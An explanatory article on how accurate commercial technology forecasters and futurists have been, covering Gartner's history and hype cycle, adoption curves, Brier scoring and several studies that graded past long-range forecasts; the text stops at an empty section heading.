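# The track record of commercial technology forecasters and futurists

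## Who sells technology forecasts, and what they sell

Commercial technology forecasters sell predictions about which technologies will spread, how fast, and how they will affect the people and companies that use them. Most of their customers are large organisations, such as a bank choosing a software supplier or a ministry planning a computer system that has to last ten years. The sellers range from Gartner, a listed American company with about 20,000 employees, to individual authors who live on books and speaking fees.

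Commercial technology forecasts appear in budgets, business plans and newspapers, usually without any record of how earlier ones turned out. There are three questions to ask about them: how often they come true, whether they err mostly in one direction (promising too much too soon or overlooking what later mattered), and how much influence they have compared with calibrated methods. In calibrated methods, forecasters state probabilities and check them against outcomes, so that events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

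### The sellers

Industry analysts work for research firms such as Gartner, IDC and Forrester. Each analyst studies a technology market and advises both its buyers and its sellers. Management consultancies such as McKinsey and Deloitte also publish forecasts, usually for free, and earn their fees from the projects that clients commission afterwards. Futurists write, speak or consult for a living about the longer-term future. Some work alone, and others belong to organisations that specialise in foresight, such as the Institute for the Future, a Californian non-profit founded in 1968. Foresight work sets out several possible futures to prepare a client, without claiming to predict which will happen.

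Analyst firms have left the longest written record. According to *The Tech Sector Analysts*, an Information Age article from about 2003, the first was International Data Corporation (IDC), which dates from the 1960s and had little competition for nearly two decades. IDC mainly counted how many machines each manufacturer had sold and worked out its market share. This did little to help customers judge whether a manufacturer's claims were true.

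Gideon Gartner had worked at IBM and then on Wall Street, where *Institutional Investor* ranked him the top technology analyst every year from 1972 to 1977. In 1979 he and David Stein founded the Gartner Group. IBM dominated computing at the time, and customers who bought a machine risked having IBM's next announcement make it obsolete. The firm won credibility by forecasting those announcements accurately. Information Age suggests that Gartner's contacts inside IBM helped. These forecasts were relatively easy because they looked only a short time ahead and concerned plans that one company had already made. Few of the forecasts the industry sells today have either advantage.

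Gartner also changed the format and the clientele. His analysts wrote one-page notes where rivals wrote long reports, and he wanted the notes to be controversial. He sold to computer makers, their customers and investors, so the firm could sell what it learned from one group to the others. He tied sales commissions, and the bonuses of analysts and managers, to growth in "contract value", the annual value of active subscriptions. The company's management still calls contract value its most important metric.

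By 1983 Gartner had 80 analysts and revenue of about $8 million. It went public in 1986. The advertising group Saatchi & Saatchi bought it in 1988 and sold it in a buyout two years later, and it returned to the stock market in 1993. AMR Research, Forrester and Meta Group were founded as competitors during the 1980s, and Information Age counted more than 200 analyst groups in its survey of the trade. Gartner later bought Meta and AMR, and Forrester bought Giga Information Group, which Gideon Gartner had started after leaving his own company.

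The result is a lopsided industry. Gartner had revenue of $6.5 billion in 2025 and 20,244 employees at the end of the year, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. About 2,400 of them are experts who produce the research and advice that the rest of the company sells. Gartner had 13,300 client organisations, down from 15,200 in 2022, though revenue grew by about a fifth over the same years. Growth has since slowed. Griffin (2026), in *Gartner (NYSE: IT) raises its full-year outlook*, reported third-quarter revenue of $1.5 billion, down 1.3% from a year before because Gartner had sold a subsidiary. Without that business, revenue rose 2.4%. Contract value was $5.3 billion. Forrester (2026) reported contract value of $283.2 million at the end of June, roughly a nineteenth of Gartner's. Its headcount fell from 1,608 to 1,485 in the year to autumn 2025, according to Daily Research News' *Forrester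 Revenue Tumbles Again in Q3* (2025).

Technology vendors now employ perhaps 10,000 people, full-time or part-time, to manage their dealings with analysts. Much of the work is preparing for briefings, where a vendor presents its product and the analyst asks for evidence. The financial start-up Juvo, founded in 2014, had trouble in these meetings because its product fitted no existing market category. It hired specialists in analyst relations, who helped it present itself as a supplier of "Financial Identity as a Service". Analysts took up the new category, an article in *Forbes* soon followed, and large companies including Mastercard joined in. *After Hype* (Pollock and Williams, 2026), a book-length study of the field, says that hype has become a business in its own right. The Juvo case also shows that analysts who make forecasts about a new market may have helped to define it.

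### Four products and their customers

The best-known product is Gartner's hype cycle, a chart on which expectations of a technology rise to a peak, fall into a trough and recover to a plateau. Gartner introduced it in 1995 and produces new versions every year for many fields, placing each technology on the curve and estimating how many years it will take to reach the plateau. In August 2023, Gartner put generative AI at the peak and expected it to deliver transformational benefit within two to five years. The chart circulates freely, but the full report goes to subscribers. Most subscribers are buyers of technology, and vendors accounted for a little under a quarter of contract value, according to Gartner's *2024 Annual Report*.

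A market-size forecast gives the sales, users or units that a technology will have by a certain year. In 1999 Gartner forecast that the worldwide market for application service providers, companies that rent out software over a network, would be worth some $25 billion by 2004. Two years later the bottom had dropped out of that market, as Information Age recalled, and it was worth a fraction of the sum. Vendors are the natural customers for such figures, along with investors, because a large number helps a product manager to win a budget and a start-up to raise money. (It also helps the research firm to sell further reports on the same market, an incentive whose effects need separate treatment.)

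Dated predictions are published statements that something will be true by a named year, usually with no probability attached. Gartner (2026) published several in the autumn under the heading "Top Strategic Predictions for 2027 and Beyond". It predicts that physical AI systems such as robots and drones will assist 80% of front-line workers at international companies by 2030, and that more than 10 billion autonomous software agents will clog public services by the end of that year. Nobody buys these predictions individually. Newspapers and trade sites reprint them for free, which advertises Gartner, and its analysts present them at conferences. Gartner's conference business brought in $645 million from attendees and exhibitors in 2025.

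Books and trend reports make longer-range or looser forecasts. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil forecast human-level machine intelligence for 2029 and a wholesale transformation of human life for 2045. Readers buy such books, and conference hosts then pay the writers to talk about them. Trend reports tend to be free or included in a subscription, and to lead to consulting work. Their claims can be hard to test. Gibson (2026), in *These are Gartner's top strategic technology trends for 2027*, introduces the latest list as trends that Gartner believes organisations need to explore, a claim that events in 2027 will not confirm or refute.

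Most technology forecasts are sold as part of a bundle. A Gartner subscriber pays for a research library and conversations with analysts, over a minimum term that is typically twelve months, and individual forecasts are not priced separately. Many clients who read a prediction for 2030 in 2026 will decide whether to renew long before they can check it. They can judge immediately, however, whether the firm covers the subjects they care about. Gartner uses a neural-network system to identify the most urgent topics from clients' searches and questions, and says its analysts then write to those priorities.

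### Forecasts, scenarios and advice

When a prediction fails, its author often replies that it was never meant as a prediction. Sometimes this is fair, so the distinctions matter.

A forecast is a claim that an event will happen by some date, ideally with a probability. A conditional forecast claims that the event will happen if a stated condition is met. It is wrong if the condition is met but the event does not happen, and nobody can judge it if the condition is never met. A scenario describes a possible future without claiming that it will happen. Advice recommends an action, and whether the action is wise depends on the possible gains and losses as well as their probabilities.

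Gartner published one figure in two of these forms within two months. In September Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2029 employers would need to rehire 30% of the workers they had laid off and replaced with AI, often at a significantly higher cost. On 28 October Gartner (2026) repeated the figure for 2029 under a headline that added the condition "if Organizations Don't Overhaul Workforce Planning". If the true share turns out to be 10%, the September prediction will have been wrong, but Gartner could still defend the October headline by arguing that employers did overhaul their planning, perhaps because they had read the warning. That argument would be difficult to settle because neither summary defines an overhaul.

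An estimate from the same month is closer to a scenario. Gartner (2026) calculated that more than $3.5 trillion of spending on AI infrastructure "could be exposed to impairment" by the end of 2030 if AI providers keep up their current pace of capital spending. Impairment is the accounting term for writing down an asset that has lost value. The estimate is based on a break-even calculation, which found that the owners of AI data centres would need $8.5 trillion in cumulative revenue through 2030 to cover their announced capital spending, their financing costs and a 12% return on their investment. Investors can compare that figure with what the data centres actually earn. But the impairment estimate is nearly unfalsifiable as a prediction, because "could be exposed" is compatible with large write-downs and with none.

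Advice can be sound even when the forecast that came with it is wrong. One of the autumn predictions is that by 2030, 80% of organisations with public-facing AI will have suffered a "cost exhaustion attack", in which outsiders deliberately run up the organisation's AI bill. Gartner recommends spending controls and closer monitoring. If such controls cost a company $10,000 and would save it $200,000 in an attack, they are worth buying whenever the chance of an attack is above 5%. The recommendation would therefore still be sound if only 15% of these organisations had been attacked by 2030, far below the predicted 80%.

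That defence doesn't cover clients who set a budget by the 80% figure, because it was a bad number. Clients who needed to know only that the risk was above 5% had no use for the figure at all. The fair way to judge a forecast is by what its author claimed at the time, as a customer would have read it at face value. By that test, a sentence that begins "By 2030, 80% of" is a forecast even if advice follows it.

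### The S-shaped curve of adoption

Behind most forecasts of how a technology will spread, including the plateau at the end of the hype cycle, lies a simple picture. Few people use the technology at first. Then growth accelerates as users attract other users and prices fall, and finally it slows as the supply of new customers runs out. Plotted against time, the number of users traces a stretched letter S. The usual formula for it is the logistic curve:

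N(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

Here N is the number of users at time t, K is the ceiling at which adoption levels off, r is the initial growth rate, and m is the time when adoption reaches half of K.

The ceiling K barely affects the early part of the curve. While N is small, the formula is almost the same as plain exponential growth, N ≈ C·e^(rt), where C = K·e^(−rm). Forecasters can therefore estimate r and C from early sales figures but not K, because a high ceiling reached late and a low ceiling reached soon can give the same C. The growth rate at any moment is r(1 − N/K), so a product that has reached 5% of its ceiling is growing only 5% more slowly than it did at the start (4.75% a month instead of 5%, for example). Ordinary noise in sales data hides a difference of that size.

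Two imaginary products each start with 100,000 users and at first roughly double every year. One will level off at 10 million users and the other at 100 million.

| Year | Users if the ceiling is 10 million | Users if the ceiling is 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 198,000 | 200,000 |
| 2 | 388,000 | 399,000 |
| 3 | 748,000 | 794,000 |
| 5 | 2.4 million | 3.1 million |
| 7 | 5.6 million | 11.4 million |
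| 10 | 9.1 million | 50.6 million |

After three years the two differ by about 6%, well within the error of many market surveys. After ten years they differ more than fivefold. Real cases are worse because a technology may not follow a logistic curve at all. Some take off and then collapse, as application service providers did.

Analysts can't get the ceiling from early sales, so they have to base it on a count of possible customers, a comparison with an older product, or their own opinion. Around the turn of the century, for example, opinions differed on how much electronic commerce there would be between businesses in 2004. Giga forecast $4.4 trillion and Gartner forecast $7.29 trillion, two-thirds more. Different definitions of electronic commerce may explain part of the gap. Information Age printed both numbers under the label "dodgy forecasts", next to the gross domestic product of the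 United States in 2001, $10.1 trillion. The comparison is a little unfair, because sales between businesses count the same goods each time they are resold on the way to the final customer, while GDP counts only the value added.

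## How past predictions are graded, and what large samples show

Lists of failed forecasts, such as the "dodgy" ones in Information Age, prove little, because anyone with the opposite view can list forecasts that look prescient. Most arguments about long-range forecasting use such lists, according to *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a review by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know how far it could rely on these forecasts. A fairer test is to take one or more whole documents and grade every prediction that is clear enough to check.

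Four studies have graded between 81 and 435 forecasts each. Their hit rates (the share of graded predictions judged correct) range from 14%, for one group of forecasts, to 76%. Much of this spread comes from differences in what the graders counted as a success, and the forecasters probably did not differ that much in ability. The grading rules therefore need explaining before the results.

### From a document to a score

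The largest of the four studies shows the grading steps most clearly. Bryce Space and Technology, a Virginia research firm, graded forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead. Open Philanthropy commissioned the work, and Mullins (2018) reported the results to it in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*.

Open Philanthropy chose 17 documents published between 1964 and 2000, including *Limits to Growth*, two NASA outlooks and the first assessment report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Bryce dropped one that only cited other people's forecasts, and its researchers extracted 769 forecasts from the remaining 16, taking as many as they could from each to limit bias.

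The researchers then discarded forecasts they could not assess. A forecast needed a time frame of at least ten years, a due date far enough in the past, a method that the researchers could identify, and reasonably specific wording. Only eight of the 769 failed, partly because the firm's rules had already kept the vaguest statements out of the database. Bryce gave loose terms fixed meanings. "Soon" meant one to five years, "several" meant four to ten, and "significant" growth meant more than 15%. "Will", "should", "likely" and "probably" all counted as a claim that the event would happen, so cautious and confident forecasts were treated alike. Statements with "may" or "could" did not count as forecasts, which would have excluded Gartner's estimate that $3.5 trillion of AI spending "could be exposed to impairment".

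Next the researchers looked up what had happened, using at least two independent sources where they could find them. This can be difficult. For example, a 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000 at about 232 million, but the two sources they found disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over. The researchers verified 435 forecasts, 57% of those they could assess, and left out the rest for lack of time or reliable information. Nobody knows whether the other 43% would have done better or worse. About two in five of the 435 took at least a moderate amount of interpretation.

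Few long-range forecasts name exactly the right year, so graders have to decide how large an error to allow. Bryce allowed an error of up to 30% of the horizon, the time between when a forecast was made and the date it predicted. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 counted as correct if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. If the forecaster gave a range of dates, the event had to fall within it. By these rules, 152 of the 435 forecasts (35%) were correct.

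Bryce also measured how many years each forecast missed by. The signed timing error is the year the event happened minus the year predicted, so a technology predicted for 1990 that arrived in 1987 has a signed error of −3 years and an absolute error of 3. Analysts need both figures. If one event comes five years late and another five years early, the average signed error is zero, which correctly shows no bias in either direction, but the average absolute error is five years.

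Treating every forecast as a prediction of an exact date produces some odd results. In 1964 a panel at RAND, the American defence think tank, predicted that by 1984 soldiers would be using a light, rocket-type personal weapon. Such a weapon, the bazooka, had existed since 1942. The date rule counts the forecast as a failure, 42 years out, although most readers take "by 1984" to mean 1984 or earlier. Bryce's researchers suspected, probably correctly, that they had misunderstood the forecast. Before running its statistical tests, the firm removed the twelve forecasts with the largest timing errors, five of which concerned events that had already happened when the forecaster wrote. Open Philanthropy listed the date rule among the study's limitations and advised against drawing major conclusions from the results.

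### Why a hit rate does not measure skill

Anyone can get a high hit rate by choosing easy questions, such as whether the world's population will be larger than 5 billion in ten years (Open Philanthropy's example), and a low hit rate can be respectable if the questions were hard. On a page titled *Predictions*, the publishers of the State of AI Report, an annual review, grade their own forecasts from the 2018 to 2024 reports. They count 31 hits, 8 partial hits and 20 misses, a hit rate of 53%, or 59% if each partial hit counts as half. The publishers argue that a coin flip is the wrong comparison because most of their predictions were about unusual events, such as a particular acquisition collapsing within a year.

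A forecaster's hit rate has to be judged against the base rate, which is how often events of a given kind happen. Suppose one announced acquisition in ten collapses. A forecaster who predicts that every deal will go through is right 90% of the time but provides no useful information. If another forecaster names ten deals that will collapse and is right about five, the hit rate is only 50%, but that is five times the base rate for collapses.

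A hit rate also leaves out confidence. If half of a forecaster's predictions come true, that is a poor result for someone who was 90% sure of each and a good one for someone who was 50% sure. Graders can take confidence into account by checking calibration, the match between stated probabilities and outcomes. To put confidence and outcomes into one number, researchers often use the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened:

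Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here N is the number of predictions, p is the probability the forecaster gave to each, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better, and zero is perfect.

Suppose six of ten predictions come true, and lower scores are better. A forecaster who stated all ten as certain scores 0 on each hit and 1 on each miss, for an average of 0.40. One who gave each prediction a 60% chance scores 0.16 on each hit and 0.36 on each miss, for an average of 0.24. One who gave each a 50% chance scores 0.25 regardless of the outcomes. The hit rate is 60% in all three cases, but the forecaster who was certain scores far worse than the one who gave every prediction a 50% chance.

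The 60% forecaster beat the coin-flipper by only 0.01, and that gain came entirely from knowing the base rate. To do better, a forecaster has to tell the likelier predictions from the less likely ones. Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to five predictions, of which four come true, and 40% to the other five, of which two come true. That forecaster scores 0.20. Both this forecaster and the one who said 60% every time are perfectly calibrated, so calibration alone does not show much skill either.

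This arithmetic requires probabilities, but in the long-range exercises that Open Philanthropy looked at, forecasters mostly gave none or used words such as "possibly". To judge skill without probabilities, graders must compare the forecasters with a made-up baseline. Mullins used a random guesser who makes forecasts with horizons of 1 to 36 years, where the event is equally likely to happen in any of 59 years. For a forecast t years ahead, the 30% tolerance gives a window of 1 + 0.6t years, which is 7 years when t is 10. The guesser's chance of success is the length of the window divided by 59, which averages 21% over all the horizons.

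This figure depends heavily on the tolerance, so a hit rate quoted without its tolerance is close to meaningless. The guesser succeeds 1.6% of the time if the event has to happen in exactly the predicted year, 33% with a tolerance of 50% of the horizon, and 60% with a tolerance of 100%.

Mullins concluded that every forecasting method in the sample did better than random guessing. The figures support this for trend analysis, models and scenarios, but not for expert opinion. After Bryce removed the extreme cases, forecasts from expert opinion succeeded 17% of the time, compared with 21% for random guessing. The statistical test could show only that a shortfall of this size might be due to chance, not that the experts did better than guessing.

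Open Philanthropy did not find random guessing a convincing baseline. The baseline assumes that every event eventually happens, but Bryce had dates of occurrence for only 236 of the 423 forecasts in its tests. It also includes forecasts one to nine years ahead, although the study contained none. Restricting the same formula to horizons of 10 to 36 years raises the baseline to 25%.

### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

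In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who had co-founded the Hudson Institute, published *The Year 2000* with Anthony Wiener. The book lists a hundred technical innovations that they considered "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Albright gave the list to eight judges from industry and universities with experience in a range of sciences.

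The judges worked independently and rated each innovation as 1 ("Bingo"), 2 ("Okay"), 3 ("Not Yet"), 4 ("Oops") or 5 ("What?", short for "What were they thinking?"). About 45 of the 100 forecasts had an average rating of 2 or better, the threshold for counting as accurate. The highest-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication, pervasive business use of computers, and television broadcast from satellites directly to homes. The lowest-rated were human hibernation for months or years and the use of nuclear explosives for digging and mining.

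About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct, compared with less than about 50% in every other field. Albright thought this was because these technologies were already getting steadily cheaper and more capable by 1967, so forecasters could extend a visible trend. That explanation fits the result, but it came after the fact, and a fair test would require someone to identify the steady trends in advance.

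In *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (2016), Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy concluded that Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident, given that only 45% of their forecasts came true. They had written that responsible opinion could be found to call each of their hundred innovations very likely, and that they themselves probably shared that view for 90% to 95% of the list. They also listed 25 "less likely" possibilities, on which they would have bet at even money, give or take a factor of five. That implies probabilities between about 17% and 83%, and they must have thought the first hundred likelier still. If they had given each of the hundred a 90% chance and 45 came true, their Brier score would be 0.45, worse than the 0.25 for someone who gave every item a 50% chance.

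Muehlhauser acknowledges two points in their defence. It is unclear how far the book was meant as a forecast (its subtitle calls it a "framework for speculation"). And nobody asked other experts in 1967 to put odds on the same hundred items, so there is no way to tell how hard the items were to predict. He also notes that the judges disagreed most about loosely worded items, such as new techniques for keeping fit.

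The hit rate seems fairly solid, because two other gradings produced similar rates. The futurist Andy Hines graded the same hundred forecasts and judged that 49% had clearly happened by the turn of the century and another 25% had come close. Bryce graded 32 forecasts from the book, including some on population and the labour force, and found that 12 (38%) had succeeded.

### Military technology in 2020

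A later panel of ten senior Army scientists gave much higher marks. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), by Kott and Perconti of the US Army Research Laboratory, covers 81 statements about the weapons and equipment of 2020. The statements came from a news magazine article, a think-tank report, a Brookings Institution book, papers from an Army planning project and an adventure novel by an Army intelligence officer, all from around the 1990s. The scientists graded the statements in their own fields and gave part marks for forecasts that were partly right.

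The average mark was 0.76. Of the 81 statements, 66 (81%) earned at least half marks, and 72 (89%) pointed to a line of research that was still active and making progress. The paper reports all three figures as measures of accuracy, but only the first two depend much on whether the forecasts came true.

It was also easier for a forecast to count as correct than in most commercial settings. A statement counted as true if, in any technologically developed country, a prototype had passed its tests, a company was offering the system for sale, or a military was using it even experimentally. Kott and Perconti chose this rule because armies often wait for a war before they buy a new weapon in quantity, so adoption is a poor measure of whether the technology is ready. But a company that buys a forecast usually wants to know about adoption. However, the grading was strict about hedging. Where a source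 had written that something was possible if research went well, Kott and Perconti reworded it as a flat statement that the technology would be available by 2020.

Information technology again did best. Statements about sensors averaged 0.95 and those about cyber and electronic warfare 0.94, while those about weapons fired at visible targets averaged 0.50. Kott and Perconti treat this as support for Albright's finding. Some of the gap, however, arose because the nine statements about weapons fired at visible targets included two pairs of predictions that could not both be true. In one pair, one source predicted that no ground or air platform would have laser weapons, while others predicted that a laser on one aircraft would be able to destroy another. The other pair contained a similar contradiction about electromagnetic guns.

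Kott and Perconti did not count the technologies that were in use by 2020 but that nobody had predicted. They call an error of omission, the failure to flag a technology that turns out to matter, "just as serious" as a false alarm. Any study that starts by extracting predictions from documents has the same limitation, because it does not mark a report down for overlooking even the most important invention of its period.

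### Horizon and timing

Before its study for Open Philanthropy, the same firm, then called the Tauri Group, graded 300 technology forecasts for the US Department of Defense. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested whether nine attributes of a forecast affected its accuracy, and only two had a statistically significant effect. Forecasts were more accurate when they used quantitative methods and when they had shorter time horizons. According to Kott and Perconti's account of the results, forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded 38% to 39% of the time, and those for 11 years or more only 14%.

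Mullins, who had also worked on the earlier study, found no such effect in the later one. The success rate was 34% for forecasts exactly ten years ahead, 33% for those of 11 to 20 years and 36% for those of more than 20 years.

| Study | Forecasts | What counted as a success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations, 1967 to 2000 | Average rating of "Okay" or better from eight judges | About 45% |
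| Fye and colleagues | 300 on technology | Event within 30% of the horizon | 38–39% up to ten years, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 435 on technology, population, the economy and other subjects, all ten years or more ahead | Event within 30% of the horizon, or within the stated range | 35% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 on military technology in 2020 | Working system anywhere by 2020, with part marks | 0.76 average |

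The two studies conflict less than they appear to. The later one included no forecasts with horizons under ten years, so Mullins could not have found a drop in accuracy between short and long horizons even if one existed. The studies do disagree about forecasts beyond ten years, which succeeded 14% of the time in one sample and about a third of the time in the other.

Subject matter does not explain this. The later sample included many population forecasts, which are easier because populations change slowly, but its technology forecasts alone succeeded 37% of the time. The length of the horizon does not directly explain it either. The earlier study excluded forecasts of more than 20 years as outliers, according to Kott and Perconti, while such forecasts make up 60% of the later sample. But for forecasts of 11 to 20 years, where the two samples overlap, the later sample still has a success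 rate of 33%.

The choice of documents is a more likely explanation. Open Philanthropy picked its 17 partly for analytical rigour, which should favour good forecasts. Accuracy also varied widely between documents. The two NASA outlooks were right 34 times out of 65, perhaps because NASA did much of the work in the field it was predicting. The 1964 RAND report, which was based on asking experts, was right less than one time in five. With so few documents, swapping two or three could change the overall accuracy considerably, though leaving out the NASA outlooks lowers it only to 32%.

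The tolerance rule probably also helped to flatten the results. It allows an error of 30% of the forecast's horizon, so longer-range forecasts get wider windows. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 had a window of seven years, but one made in 1967 for 2000 had a window of about 20. By Mullins's own table, a random guess has a 12% chance of success at ten years and a 32% chance at thirty. A success rate of 34% is therefore nearly three times chance for a ten-year forecast and hardly better than chance for a thirty-year one. These ratios are rough because random guessing is a doubtful baseline, as already explained, but equal hit rates at different horizons do not mean equal accuracy under this rule. The earlier study used the same tolerance, and its long-range forecasts did much worse despite their wider windows, which makes the decline it found more convincing.

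Fye and colleagues and Mullins both found that forecasters were as likely to predict an event too late as too early. In the later sample, the average signed error was within a year and a half of zero for models, scenarios and both kinds of trend analysis, while the average absolute error was between five and seven years. Expert opinion was the exception. The events that experts predicted and that did happen came on average about six years sooner than predicted, although there were only 19 of them.

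This calculation covers only events that happened, so it can't show whether forecasters promise too much too soon. An event that never happens has no date, so it has no timing error and drops out of the average. In the later sample, 187 of the 423 forecasts (44%) are left out because they have no event date. Some of them said that a situation would stay the same, and Bryce did not look for dates for those. Many of the others must have predicted things that still had not happened by 2018. If a forecaster predicted ten inventions, and five arrived on time on average while the other five never arrived, the forecaster would appear unbiased in these figures.

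In the earlier study, Fye and colleagues reported that experts were best at predicting whether an event would happen, and quantitative methods at predicting when. That finding did not hold in the later sample, where only 19 of the 58 expert forecasts (33%) had come true at any date, compared with 52 of the 78 from quantitative trend analysis (67%). However, nearly all those expert forecasts came from the RAND report, and all the qualitative trend forecasts came from a single NASA document, so comparing methods in this sample largely means comparing a few documents.

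### How little comes from commercial firms

Very few of these forecasts came from the kind of firm that sells forecasts today. Bryce used 16 documents. Ten came from governments or international bodies such as the United Nations, and five from what Bryce classed as industry organisations, including RAND and the Club of Rome. Bryce classed the remaining one, Kahn and Wiener's book, as the work of a strategic analysis firm. That book, which Albright also graded, supplied 32 of the 435 verified forecasts, or 7%. Kott and Perconti used nothing from a market research firm, though there is no shortage of material. They cite a count of at least 23 organisations worldwide whose main product for outside customers is technology forecasting.

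A success rate of 35% for UN agencies, NASA and the Club of Rome is therefore weak evidence about the accuracy of Gartner or IDC. Commercial analysts usually look only a few years ahead, which should make them more accurate, but they also have something to sell, which could make them less so.

*How Accurate Are Your Forecasts?* (Hines, 2009) offers the nearest thing to a large sample of paid work. Hines graded 107 forecasts for 2025 that he and two colleagues had prepared in the 1990s for 18 large organisations. He rated 71 of them, or 66%, "on track", but only four of the 107 had already come true, so most of his grades were themselves predictions, made 16 years early by one of the forecasters. He rated a one-third fall in energy use per person in the advanced nations as on track, while conceding that on present trends it would not happen by 2025. More than a dozen fellow futurists also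 graded the list at his request, and their average mark was 3.42 out of 5, against his own 4.05. The choice of grader can make a far larger difference. Ray Kurzweil has claimed that 78% of his predictions were exactly right, while Dan Luu, applying stricter rules, put the figure at 7%.

Since 2024 the large samples have come from statisticians. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) tested models on 2,393 cases from 2005 to 2023. In each case a model estimated the probability that a particular technological capability would advance in a particular year. The researchers then compared these probabilities with how often advances occurred, a proper test of calibration that none of the four older studies could carry out. The simplest model used four measures of a capability's past progress. Adding twenty indicators about the products on the market made the forecasts worse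 in most years, and advances occurred less often than the higher probabilities implied. But this was a back-test on historical data, and no customer ever received the predictions.

Even academics rarely do such testing. Of the 327 papers read in full for the review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), only 25 described their technique and data clearly and checked their forecasts against held-back data. Smaller checks exist for particular fields. Epoch AI, for example, compared numerical forecasts of AI progress in 2025 with the outcomes and found that some were too high and others too low.

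Nobody appears to have published a large, independently graded sample of commercial firms' forecasts in that time. The firms instead publish reviews of forecasts they select themselves. Forrester's *How Accurate Were Our Predictions For 2025?*, for example, covers "some of" the year's hits and misses, so it cannot be used to calculate a hit rate.

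## How Gartner places technologies on its hype cycle

Grading a hype cycle first requires establishing what Gartner claims when it places a technology at a given point on the chart. Gartner's *The 2025 Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence Goes Beyond GenAI* (2025) advertises more than 130 hype cycles, covering fields as broad as artificial intelligence and as narrow as its use on IT help desks. Analysts place every point by judgement, and some of the firm's rules make the results hard to check later.

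### Two curves in one

Every hype cycle chart uses the same curve, which joins two simpler ones. The left side is a bell curve of enthusiasm, which rises as vendors and the press take up a new technology and falls when early users are disappointed. The right side is an S-curve of technical maturity, where performance improves slowly, then quickly, then hardly at all. The trough is the period after the excitement has faded and before the product is good.

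*Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (Linden and Fenn, 2003), Gartner's guide to the charts, tied the five stages to market conditions that an outsider could in principle check. The table gives the guide's description under the stages' current names.

| Stage | What happens | Products | Adoption by the target audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation trigger | A breakthrough, demonstration or announcement attracts publicity | Usually only laboratory prototypes | None to speak of |
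| Peak of inflated expectations | Start-ups crowd in, and the first problems show | First generation, expensive and heavily customised | Almost none |
| Trough of disillusionment | Trials fail in public, and vendors merge or close | Early products, with improvements | Under 5% |
| Slope of enlightenment | A wider range of companies learn where the technology works | Second and third generation | From under 5% to about 30% |
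| Plateau of productivity | Mainstream use begins | Ready to use out of the box | About 30% and rising |

Neither axis has units. The vertical axis shows expectations (Gartner labelled it "visibility" in 2003), and the horizontal axis shows progress towards maturity. Linden and Fenn explain that each technology has its own vertical scale, so a specialised one such as mesh networking could be at its peak and still attract less attention than web services. All technologies are plotted on the same curve, so analysts choose only how far along it each one has come, and the curve determines its height.

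Gartner's analysts place a technology mainly by the amount of hype early on, when nobody knows much about its performance, and later by its maturity and adoption. A move from the peak to the trough may therefore mean only that press coverage has become negative, while a move from the slope to the plateau should mean that more companies are using the product.

### From research note to annual chart

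Jackie Fenn drew the first hype cycle in 1995, during her first year at Gartner. She borrowed the style of the stage names from *The Pilgrim's Progress*, John Bunyan's allegory of a journey through despair to salvation. She also drew on economists' theories of long waves of boom and bust, but gave her curve a stable ending.

David Gerard, a system administrator and critic of blockchain promotion, traces the idea behind Gartner's hype cycle to an earlier graph, which Howard Fosdick published in a 1992 magazine article. It shows publicity for a technology peaking well before the technology is useful to an IT department. Linden and Fenn also credit Fosdick, in a parenthesis. Gerard complains that Gartner dropped the most useful part of Fosdick's work, which was the attempt to tell technologies with a future from those without one. Fosdick did not assume that a hyped technology would recover.

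Fenn's chart first appeared in a one-off research note. Clients then asked her at conferences whether she would update it, and colleagues started putting technologies from their own fields on the curve. In 1999 one colleague used it in an analysis of e-business to predict the dotcom crash, and the chart became famous. Fenn told Pollock and Williams, whose *After Hype* has a chapter on how Gartner makes the charts, that this was "a really nice validation".

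Gartner's placement of e-business near the peak of the hype cycle in 1999 is limited evidence of foresight. The curve shows every technology crashing after its peak, so putting e-business there meant predicting a crash. The skill lay in judging that the peak had come. This one success, recalled by the chart's inventor, can't show how often Gartner's analysts get that judgement right.

### What a point on the curve asserts

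A technology's position on the curve mainly describes its present state. It also implies what will happen next, since the curve runs in one direction, but not when. The only dated forecast on the chart is a separate label that puts the time until the technology reaches the plateau at less than two years, two to five, five to ten, or more than ten. Gartner labels a technology "obsolete before plateau" if it expects the technology to fail in the market or a competing one to overtake it. None of the labels comes with a probability.

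Gartner judges a technology's position on the curve separately from its time label, so a technology further along the curve will not necessarily mature first. *Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence, 2024* (June 2024) placed composite AI, which combines several AI techniques in one system, at the innovation trigger. Yet Gartner expected it to become the standard way of developing AI systems within two years. Generative AI had already passed the peak, but its label was two to five years.

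Gartner's time bands are slightly wider than the 30% tolerance that Bryce used in its study of long-range forecasts. "Two to five years" means 3.5 years, give or take 43%, and "five to ten" means 7.5 years, give or take 33%. "More than ten years" can be wrong only if the technology arrives sooner.

Even so, some of the labels are bold. In 2024, embodied AI, in which an AI model is designed together with the physical or virtual body it will control, had reached less than 1% of its target audience. Gartner predicted that it would reach the plateau in two to five years. If the plateau still starts at about 30% adoption, as it did in 2003, embodied AI's share must grow at least thirtyfold by June 2029 to meet that forecast. On the logistic curve, the share would have to slightly more than double every year at first, even if the whole audience eventually adopts it.

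Linden and Fenn say, however, that the target audience may widen as a technology develops, or shrink to a niche. A grader who doesn't define the audience at the outset could find that fewer than 30% of all companies adopted a product, but well over 30% of those that turned out to want it did.

### How a point gets its place

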